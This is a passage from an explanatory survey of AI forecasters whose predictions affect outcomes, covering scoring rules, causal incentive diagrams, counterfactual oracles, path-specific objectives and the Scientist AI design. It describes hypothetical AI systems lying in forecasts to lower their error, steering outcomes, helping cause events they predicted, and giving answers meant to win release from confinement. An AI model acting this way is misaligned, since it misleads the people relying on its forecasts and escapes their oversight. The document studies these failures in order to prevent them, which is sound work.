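Oesterheld and colleagues proved that any scoring rule with such a guarantee has the drawback of rewarding accuracy far more at some probabilities than at others. They compare this to paying a human forecaster millions of dollars for accuracy near two thirds and a few cents near one half. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small if the developer knows only a limit on the influence.

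Another approach is to ask for a separate forecast for each action people might take in response. This can stop a forecast from changing what it predicts, as with medical forecasts for a stated treatment. But Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) show in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* that a forecaster may still gain by lying, because the forecasts affect which action people choose.

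Suppose a company asks an AI how likely each of two advertising campaigns is to succeed, then runs the one with the higher forecast. The first would succeed with probability 0.5 and the second with probability 0.25. If the AI is honest, the company runs the first campaign, and the AI's expected squared error is 0.25. If it instead forecasts 0.2 for the first campaign and 0.25 for the second, the company runs the second, and the expected error falls to 0.19. Because the company never runs the first campaign, nobody discovers that the AI lied about it.

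Boeken and colleagues give two remedies. The first is to reward the AI mainly for the company's success and add a smaller bonus for accuracy. A lie that moves the company to the worse campaign lowers the chance of success by 0.25, so a bonus capped at 0.25 cannot make the lie worthwhile. To use this remedy, the company must be able to state what it values and know roughly how much its options differ in value.

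The second remedy removes the reward for predictability. Suppose n borrowers receive the same forecast f, and a share r of them default. The bank scores the forecast by

(r − f)² − r(1 − r)/(n − 1),

where a lower score is better. The subtracted term corrects for chance variation in r, so the expected score is exactly (R(f) − f)². In world B, that is zero for the honest forecast of 0.10 and 0.0025 for a forecast of zero, so honesty wins. But this method needs at least two outcomes under the same forecast, which rules out one-off events such as a particular bank's collapse. It also gives all honest forecasts the same expected score, so it provides no reason to prefer a good fixed point to a bad one.

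*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) proposes asking two or more AI systems for forecasts and scoring each by how much more accurate it is than the others. Suppose two systems both give the first campaign a false forecast of 0.2. The company runs the second campaign, and both systems have the same error, so neither outscores the other. If one system instead gives the honest forecast of 0.5, and the company acts on the more favourable forecast, the company runs the first campaign. The honest system's expected error is then 0.25 and the other's is 0.34, so the honest system has the better expected score. In small simulated experiments, training models this way prevented them from learning to manipulate the choice, and could remove manipulation they had already learned. The main proof assumes that all the systems know the true probabilities.

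These methods also rely on good forecasts about actions that people may never take. Alexander reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested this about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander interviewed expected the systems to improve gradually but thought they were still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions.

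### A test based on causal diagrams

Before working out any losses, a developer can test whether an objective could reward influence. The test, from *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021), needs only a causal diagram that includes the system's decision and its reward.

Everitt and colleagues say a system has an instrumental control incentive on a quantity if controlling that quantity is a means to a higher reward. They proved that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision, through the quantity, to the reward. At the bank, one such path runs from the forecast to the interest rate, to default, and then to the accuracy score. The diagram therefore allows an incentive to control both interest rates and defaults. If the bank scored the model only on loans that had ended before the model issued any forecasts, no such path would exist.

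One example is a system that recommends posts and receives a reward for clicks. Posts affect the user's opinions, which affect clicks, so the system may gain by changing opinions. The designers could instead reward it for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original preferences, so that changing the user's opinions would bring no reward. This works only if the model predicts what the user would have clicked on originally, not what the user clicks on after months of recommendations.

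*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) shows that the same kind of path is necessary for a system to cause an outcome intentionally, under a formal definition of intention. A system can still influence a quantity without any incentive to do so. For example, a weather service's forecast may increase hotel bookings even if the service is scored only on rainfall.

A path shows only that an incentive is possible. If borrowers defaulted with probability 0.25 + 0.5f, where f is the forecast, forecasts would have a large effect on defaults. But the expected squared error would be 0.25 for every forecast, so the forecaster would gain nothing by choosing one over another.

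The designer also has to know which arrows belong in the diagram. Everitt and colleagues note that some follow from the design itself, such as the arrow from clicks to a reward for clicks. The arrow from a forecast to default doesn't follow from the design, and a lender usually can't tell from ordinary records whether it belongs. The test also can't show which of two incentives is stronger, and it works poorly when causal relationships change over time, such as a navigation app's growing effect on traffic.

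### Learners that profit from changing their own data

A learning algorithm may fail to find a strategy that would improve its score. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, call an incentive hidden if the algorithm would not learn to act on it, even with unlimited data. They built two very small "unit tests" to find out which algorithms learn to act on the incentive to change their own data.

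In the first test, a learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers, each with an average of zero, so it should predict zero for both. But if its prediction for one number is above 0.5, the other number will have no randomness on the next step. If each number has a variance of 1, predicting just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the learner's squared error now and removes 1 on the next step.

The second test is a game that a learner plays against its own previous move. Its reward in each round is as follows.

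| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always gains half a point in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by a full point. The researchers set the learner to maximise only its current reward, so it should always defect. Frequent cooperation would mean it was giving up reward now to improve its future situation.

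Ordinary learning algorithms passed both tests almost every time. The researchers then added an outer training loop called population-based training, which runs many learners at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Large populations often failed, even though the formula for scoring each prediction or move had not changed. A learner that happened to make its later predictions or moves easier scored better on them, so the outer loop copied it.

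Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each move, sometimes failed even without an outer loop, so looking further ahead was not the only cause. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating about 80 to 90 percent of the time. A learner that cooperates now has usually cooperated on the previous move too, so cooperation becomes associated with the higher rewards in the table's second row.

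Krueger and colleagues tried to prevent these failures by moving the learners between copies of the environment, so that a learner that made its environment easier would leave the benefit to the next learner. In both tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour to near the level seen in ordinary training, except in small populations with very frequent copying, where learners still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time.

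Swapping environments worked much less well in a simulation of news recommendation, and did not solve the problem there. In the simulation, showing users an article increased their interest in its topic, and users whose interests the system served poorly visited less often. Population-based training improved the recommender's accuracy faster, but it also changed users' interests more and altered the mix of users faster. The simulation included this influence by design, so the result is about how training methods exploit influence, not how much influence real recommenders have.

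A company can create an outer loop without intending to. Suppose the bank in world B tries two models in separate branches, one that forecasts 0.10 and one that forecasts zero. After a year, the first has an average squared error of about 0.09 and the second about 0.05. If the bank then installs the second model everywhere because it has the lower error, it has chosen the false forecast of zero because of that forecast's effect on borrowers. This can happen even if neither model has any information about how its forecasts affect borrowers.

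### Whether language models allow for their own influence

A model would have to anticipate the effects of its answer to exploit its influence deliberately. Direct tests of this ability are hard to find, and the recent evidence is about related abilities.

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked language models to predict their own behaviour in nine evaluations, for example whether they would give in when a user pushed back. The predictions were almost unrelated to what the models did, with a correlation of 0.04, where 1 would be a perfect match. Showing the models the exact test questions raised the correlation to 0.24. Asking about "capable AI agents in general" instead of the models themselves did just as well, at 0.28, so the improvement didn't come from the models' knowledge of themselves.

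Training a model on records of its own behaviour improved some of these predictions, but it also changed the behaviour the model was predicting. Poor self-knowledge would make it harder for a model to forecast events that depend on its own or its copies' later actions. It is weaker evidence that a model would struggle with forecasts that influence events through their human readers, since a model could understand how investors react to bad news without knowing much about itself.

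Models can also affect their later training without anticipating anything. Gao and colleagues describe self-evolving language-model systems, which influence the selection of prompts and responses for their own future training data. Updating such a model can change both its answers and the data the next version learns from.

A simple experiment could test how a model handles its influence on the answer. A researcher would tell the model that 5 percent of borrowers default if nobody publishes a forecast, and that publishing a forecast of f percent adds f/2 percentage points to the default rate. An answer of 5 percent would suggest that the model had ignored its influence. An honest model that accounted for its influence would answer 10 percent, and one that exploited it to reduce its squared error would answer zero. The experiment would show how a model responds when told about its influence,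 but a deployed model would have to work out that influence for itself.

### Would a system trained only to predict seek influence?

Some AI safety researchers have proposed building oracles, AI systems that only answer questions, which might be safer than agents that pursue goals in the world. But a very capable oracle might use its answers to make the world more predictable, perhaps at people's expense. Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein, who both worked on the scoring-rule paper, give reasons for and against expecting this.

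The best reason to doubt that a forecasting AI will choose its answers for their effects is that ordinary training never rewards influence. When a model trains on past events, the outcomes were settled before it made its predictions, so it can reduce its loss only by being more accurate. An honest policy is also simpler. A model has to estimate the probabilities in any case, and choosing answers for their effects takes further calculation that would bring no benefit during training.

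Results about repeated training support this view. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, under suitable conditions, training leads to fixed points rather than the forecasts with the best scores if each update treats the outcomes as fixed. The bank's retraining in world B is one example, and the ordinary learners that passed Krueger's tests also fit this argument.

The opposing argument is that if no past prediction affected its outcome, the same training data can't show whether the developer has built an honest forecaster or one that maximises its score. Both would have given identical answers throughout training. They may differ only after deployment, when their answers begin to affect outcomes. A lender faces a similar problem when two explanations fit all its records but disagree about scores it has never given.

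Hudson describes several ways a score-maximising forecaster could arise unintentionally. A model might learn to search through possible answers and choose the one with the best expected score. Developers or customers might keep whichever models prove most accurate in use, as the bank did with its two models. Or developers might train a powerful model by some method other than small corrections towards known outcomes.

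A system that can act as well as forecast has more ways to gain. An AI agent with access to a company's email could forecast that the company will miss a deadline, then help cause the delay. Hudson and Treutlein point out that past data contain no such opportunities, so a model that would take them looks the same in training as one that would not. A model optimizing its total accuracy over many questions might also give a poor answer now if that led people to ask it easier questions later.

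Honesty would not remove every danger either. In the bank-run example, an honest oracle could forecast either a 10 or a 90 percent chance of a run, and some feature of its design would determine which one it gave. It might simply report the first fixed point it found, with no preference between the two, and still cause the run.

The two sides disagree mainly about how a model will generalise from training, where its answers have no effect, to deployment, where they do. The argument from simplicity is plausible for a model that learns only from archived events and isn't selected for its accuracy in deployment. It is much weaker for a system that developers update or choose based on how its published forecasts turn out, because influence can then improve the results they reward. Krueger's experiments show that this kind of selection can produce influence-seeking in very small learners, but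 not how often it would do so in a large language model, which might understand its readers far better and would have learned from much text in which people try to forecast honestly.

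## AI forecasters designed to be scored only on what they did not influence

Selection can favour influence only if a forecaster's score depends on outcomes that its forecasts affected. Two proposed designs aim to remove the reward for influence. The counterfactual oracle is scored only on answers that are hidden from everyone. Scientist AI keeps the consequences of a system's answers out of its training altogether. With both designs, people still act on the answers they see, so forecasts still influence outcomes.

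### The counterfactual oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed the counterfactual oracle. In a small, randomly chosen share of rounds, software hides the system's answer from everyone, waits for the outcome and scores the answer against it. In every other round, the developers give the system a score of zero and shut it down before people read its answer.

Let F be the quantity the question asks about and o the system's answer. Let I = 1 if the software hides the answer and I = 0 if people read it. The system maximises the expected value of

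I × S(F, o),

where S is a proper scoring rule. Read rounds always contribute zero. In hidden rounds the answer can't affect F, so the best answer is the average of F across hidden rounds.

In world B, the imaginary bank's borrowers default with probability 0.05 + 0.5f after the bank sees a forecast of f. If the bank charges its ordinary interest rate when it sees no forecast, as it would after a forecast of zero, then 5 percent of borrowers default in hidden rounds, whatever the hidden forecast was. The expected squared error in those rounds is 0.0475 for a forecast of 0.05, and 0.05 for a forecast of either zero or 0.10. The true forecast of 0.05 therefore scores better than the false forecast of zero, which scored best when every outcome counted.

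But when the bank reads the forecast of 0.05, it raises its rates and 7.5 percent of borrowers default. The forecast causes the extra defaults even though the oracle gains nothing from them.

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) explains the design with diagrams whose arrows show causal influence. In rounds where someone reads the answer, the reward is always zero, so no arrow leads to it. When the answer is hidden, no arrow leads from it to the world. Neither diagram has a path from the answer, through the world, to the reward, so neither allows an incentive to control the outcome.

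The system must not be able to tell in advance which kind of round it is in. When people will read its answer, its score is zero whatever it answers, so if it knew this, the objective would give it no reason to be accurate. *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* describes a similar method that chooses training examples only after the system has acted.

### Hidden rounds as a test of influence

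People read a randomly chosen subset of the answers, so comparing outcomes in hidden and read rounds is a randomised trial of publishing the forecasts. In world B, the default rate would be 5 percent in hidden rounds and 7.5 percent in read rounds.

Armstrong and O'Rourke simulated such a case with a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 imaginary companies. If nobody saw the forecast, the companies earned between 0 and 25. If investors saw it, a company earned 70 percent of what it would otherwise have earned plus 60 percent of the forecast. So if a company would otherwise have earned 6, showing investors a forecast of 6 raised its profit to 7.8. During training, the network's error fell to zero in rounds where the forecast was hidden, but not in rounds where investors saw it.

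The comparison can miss influence if people who see no forecast happen to behave as the forecast would have led them to. Suppose world B's bank charges everyone as though their risk were 10 percent when it sees no forecast. Then 10 percent default in hidden rounds, the oracle learns to forecast 10 percent, and 10 percent default in read rounds too. The default rates match, although a forecast of 20 percent would raise the rate to 15 percent. The developer would have to vary the forecasts as well as hide them to detect this influence.

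The same design can show how much influence a system predicts its answer will have. *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* (Armstrong, 2019) describes an oracle that receives a special message when its answer will be hidden. A developer can ask it for one forecast assuming the message arrives and another without that assumption. If it forecasts that 5 percent of borrowers will default when the bank can't see its answer, and 7.5 percent when the bank reads an answer of 5 percent, it predicts that showing the bank that answer will raise the default rate by 2.5 percentage points.

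The influence a system predicts its forecast will have may differ from the influence measured in a trial. If the system predicts none and the trial measures 2.5 points, it has a poor model of its readers. A pure counterfactual oracle is never scored in rounds where people read its answer, so training doesn't correct its predictions of how readers respond. A developer could train a separate model to forecast what happens after people read the oracle's answer, and seal that model's forecasts until the outcomes are known.

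### Few scores, and answers about another world

If software hides 1 percent of answers, a system must answer 100,000 questions to receive 1,000 scores. Hiding few answers also weakens the trial. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference between 5 and 7.5 percent, the bank would need about 2,900 borrowers if it hid half the forecasts, but about 6,900 if it hid a tenth. When more forecasts are hidden, however, users get fewer of the answers they wanted. In a hospital, the patients whose forecasts were hidden would form a hold-out group that receives no warnings.

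The scoring software must also be able to judge the answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The oracle can learn to answer this only if people test the treatment in hidden rounds, when they haven't seen the oracle's answer.

The answers describe what would happen if nobody read them. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, objects that this is the wrong scenario to describe, because anyone reading an answer knows it has been read. Armstrong defends the design on the grounds that its answers are easy to interpret, whereas a forecast that accounts for its own effects could be any of several fixed points.

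How much this matters depends on how the forecast is used. A doctor deciding whether to treat a patient wants to know the risk if nobody responds to a warning, which is roughly what a counterfactual oracle forecasts. But an investor who reads a forecast of 6 and wants to know the company's actual profit needs 7.8. Publishing 7.8 wouldn't help, because investors would respond to that too, and the profit would become 8.88.

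### Rival oracles, leaks and untrained reasoning

Hiding one oracle's answer is not enough if people can read another's. Suppose two firms run counterfactual oracles for the 26 companies and rarely hide their answers at the same time. When one firm hides a forecast of 6, investors still see the other firm's forecast of 6, and the company earns 7.8. Each oracle is thus scored on a profit that its own forecast did not influence but the other's did. Both learn to forecast 7.8, which leads to a profit of 8.88, and the forecasts keep rising toward the fixed point of 10.5.

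Armstrong and O'Rourke respond that people must not ask a second oracle the same question after the first one's answer has been hidden. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) also warns that answers become harder to interpret if people who see a blank screen routinely turn to another oracle. The two firms could use one random draw to decide whether to hide both forecasts. Rival firms may not agree to this, and traders' copies of similar models pose the same problem.

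A hidden answer can also leak. If it reached the bank in 2 percent of hidden rounds, the average default rate in those rounds would be 0.05 + 0.01f. The honest forecast would then be about 5.05 percent, and the best-scoring one about 4.6 percent. A rare leak therefore has little effect when the influence is mild. It could matter far more in the case that most worried Armstrong and O'Rourke, where the system is extremely intelligent and at least one possible answer would persuade people to release it from confinement. If that answer could win a large enough reward, the system might give it even if there were only a small chance that someone would read it.

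A further objection is that a capable system might work out from general knowledge how its answers affect people, even without examples in training, and then choose answers for their effects in rounds where people read them. But this would not raise its score, which is always zero in those rounds. *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* equates the design with a form of supervised learning, and the training signal in ordinary supervised learning would also contain no reward for influence.

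That reply is sound for a system that maximises the score its designers wrote down and treats each question separately. It doesn't apply to a system that gives up accuracy now to get easier questions later. It also doesn't apply to one that has acquired some other goal, which is possible because hiding answers doesn't determine how a model will generalise from training.

### Excluding only some causal routes

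A counterfactual oracle ignores every effect of people reading its answers. Developers may want a system to use some of its effects but not others. For example, they may want a news recommender to gain readers by serving them well, but not by changing their interests.

Armstrong describes how to exclude a chosen route of influence. The designers pick a default action, and the system evaluates every other action as though the quantities along that route had the values they would have had under the default. The oracle is the special case in which the excluded influence comes from people reading the answer.

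Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, developed this idea for decisions that unfold over many steps. They call a part of the world delicate if it is hard to specify a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate manipulation, as people's political beliefs may be. Let Z be the delicate part, a the action under consideration and ā the default. The system chooses a to maximise

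E[reward after a, with Z as it would have been after ā].

In one example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns a reward of 1 and the short route earns 10, but a person is blocking the short route. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and collects 10. An agent with a path-specific objective calculates its rewards as though the person were still on the path, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long route. If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the agent takes the short route.

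Farquhar and colleagues also tried the method in the simulated news recommender built by Krueger and colleagues. The training process scored each recommender as though users' interests had never changed, or had changed as they would under random recommendations. This slowed the change in interests without noticeably reducing accuracy. Interests still changed because an accurate recommender often shows users the same topics, which strengthens their interest in those topics. Even random recommendations changed interests somewhat.

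In the experiment, the new objective removed the recommender's reward for changing users' interests but did not alter the mechanism by which articles change them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore regard their method as safe only where unintended side effects are unlikely to do harm, which they say is hard to prove.

The objective is also difficult to calculate. A recommendation affects a user's loyalty, which affects both later clicks and later interests. To exclude only the route through interests, the designers must combine the clicks that follow from the loyalty under action a with the interests that follow from the loyalty under ā, but no user ever has both histories. Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments can't identify such effects beyond a single step without further assumptions, although designers can calculate them in a simulation.

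### Scientist AI and consequence invariance

In 2025, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues at the research organisation LawZero proposed Scientist AI, a design for a system that predicts and explains without pursuing goals. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a non-technical account, divides the system into a generator, which produces hypotheses, and an estimator, which assigns them probabilities.

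The estimator learns from a fixed set of records that separate facts from claims. If a web page claims that the Earth is flat, the record shows that the page made this claim, and the estimator works out separately whether it is true. The estimator is trained to match the Bayesian posterior, the probability that follows from the records and an initial set of probabilities. The designers want it to learn what is likely to be true without learning to imitate the aims of the people who wrote the text.

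The training process must also have consequence invariance, meaning that the effects of the model's deployed outputs never feed back into its training signal. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) explain in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* that this rules out rewarding answers for what happened after people read them, or for pleasing the people who rate them. It also rules out choosing between saved versions of a model by comparing their accuracy in use, so the imaginary bank could not have chosen between its two models by their error.

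The formal definition uses reshufflings of the future that leave the past alone and swap possible futures without changing any initial probabilities, as one might swap heads and tails for a fair coin that nobody has tossed. A training process is consequence-invariant if it would treat the reshuffled predictor exactly as it treats the original.

Bengio and colleagues illustrate what consequence invariance prevents with a number that starts at zero and moves up or down by one at each step. People react to each forecast in a way that makes any predicted chance of a rise between 25 and 75 percent come true. A predictor could hold the number near 5 by forecasting a 75 percent chance of a rise when it is below 5 and a 25 percent chance when it is above, and every forecast would be correct. A consequence-invariant predictor can't do this, because it must treat 5 and −5 as mirror images. But it could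 still hold the number near zero, which is its own mirror image. The definition therefore rules out steering only where a suitable symmetry exists.

### Forecasting the effects of its own answers

Excluding consequences from the training signal doesn't stop a predictor from forecasting them. Bengio and colleagues require it to answer questions about what would happen if the system released a particular answer. In world B, it should be able to work out

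Pr(default | do(forecast = q)) = 0.05 + 0.5q

for any q. Separate software, called the scaffold, then looks for a forecast that would still be correct after its release, which here is 10 percent. If several forecasts qualify, the scaffold chooses among them by rules that people have written down in advance and can inspect, such as preferring the one with the lowest predicted risk of harm. If none does, it can choose the one that comes closest.

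Heitzig proposes that the system report a range, using a rule that leaves it no choice of answer. Under certain conditions, the range runs from the event's probability if the system gives no answer to the fixed point a reader would reach by starting at that probability and repeatedly updating. In world B, the range is 5 to 10 percent. The rule also handles cases with several fixed points, such as the bank run.

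| Design in world B | Forecast | Borrowers who default after the bank reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Scored on every outcome | 0 | 5% |
| Counterfactual oracle | 5% | 7.5% |
| Scientist AI with a fixed-point scaffold | 10% | 10% |
| Heitzig's range | 5–10% | 7.5–10%, if the bank acts on a number in the range |

In this example, the forecaster that exploits its influence causes fewer defaults than the designs that have no incentive to influence them. This result is specific to world B, where a false forecast of zero keeps interest rates low. Wiblin, summarising an interview with Bengio, compares the predictor to a weather model with no stake in the weather. Such a model's temperature forecasts can still change how many people die in a heatwave.

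The predictor also has to learn how people respond to forecasts that nobody has yet made. It can't learn this from a fixed set of records without overlap. Fornasiere and colleagues call accurately evaluating such questions an open problem, and Heitzig raises a similar difficulty. Bengio and colleagues suggest setting up small situations in which forecasts influence outcomes and adding the results to the training data. The predictor would then learn that forecasts can have effects, but not how much a forecast affects a particular bank's borrowers.

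### The 2026 safety theorem

Bengio and colleagues also proved a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. The designers name a harmful event, such as the system escaping human oversight. A guardrail withholds any answer that, by the predictor's own estimates, would raise the risk of this event too much. A predictor counts as dangerous if the answers that pass the guardrail would still raise the log-odds of the event by more than a chosen threshold, compared with never answering. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)), so an increase in risk from 1 to 2 percent raises them by about 0.7.

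Next, they sort all possible predictors into narrow bands according to their training loss. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the developers have set the network's weights at random. Let C be a limit on how many times larger training can make that share within a band. The theorem states that, at every step of training,

Pr(the predictor is dangerous) ≤ C × R.

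If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million. The proof assumes that a finite C exists and that training can't produce a kind of predictor that had no chance of arising at the start. It then averages over the bands.

The result is reassuring only if C × R is small, which Bengio and colleagues argue for but don't prove. They expect R to be small because a serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In one illustration, a chatbot harms 100 users over 100 critical exchanges each, and the guardrail must wrongly approve all 10,000 exchanges. If each error had a 1 percent chance and the errors were independent, the chance of making all of them would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They expect C to be small because a consequence-invariant process never rewards a predictor for causing the harm, though the proof itself doesn't use consequence invariance.

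That illustration depends mostly on the assumption that the errors are independent. If a single fault made the predictor underestimate the same danger in every conversation, the chance of all 10,000 errors could be closer to 1 percent. Bengio and colleagues say that the theorem doesn't assume independence and that R already counts such cases, but this leaves R unknown. They acknowledge that nobody can compute R or C directly, and that searching for dangerous predictors could show that R is large but not that it is small.

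The theorem also covers only one kind of danger and leaves out misuse, uncoordinated mistakes, interactions between several predictors, and agents that other developers build around the predictor. It measures harm by the ideal posterior, which could itself miss a hazard. It also limits a named harm rather than influence in general, so a predictor whose honest forecasts doubled loan defaults would not count as dangerous unless the designers had named that outcome.

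### Criticisms and replies

One objection is that a predictor might contain information that its answers leave out. Bengio and colleagues reply that their system must give its reasons in ordinary language, and that training penalises reasons that don't support the conclusion. They concede that this is only a partial solution, because a network may contain knowledge that it can't put into words.

Critics also doubt that a system can learn about causes from a fixed set of records without acting on the world. The records can include experiments people have run, so the system does not need to run its own. But to learn its own influence, it would need experiments that randomise forecasts, and few people have run those.

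Keeping each training run separate from the next may be the hardest condition to maintain. Bengio and colleagues allow developers to add the observed consequences of old answers to the records for a later run. If world B's bank did this and ignored the influence of earlier forecasts, its forecasts would climb towards 10 percent, as they do under ordinary retraining, even if no single run rewarded influence. Customers could also reintroduce a reward for influence by keeping whichever predictor proves most accurate in use, even if every training run was consequence-invariant.
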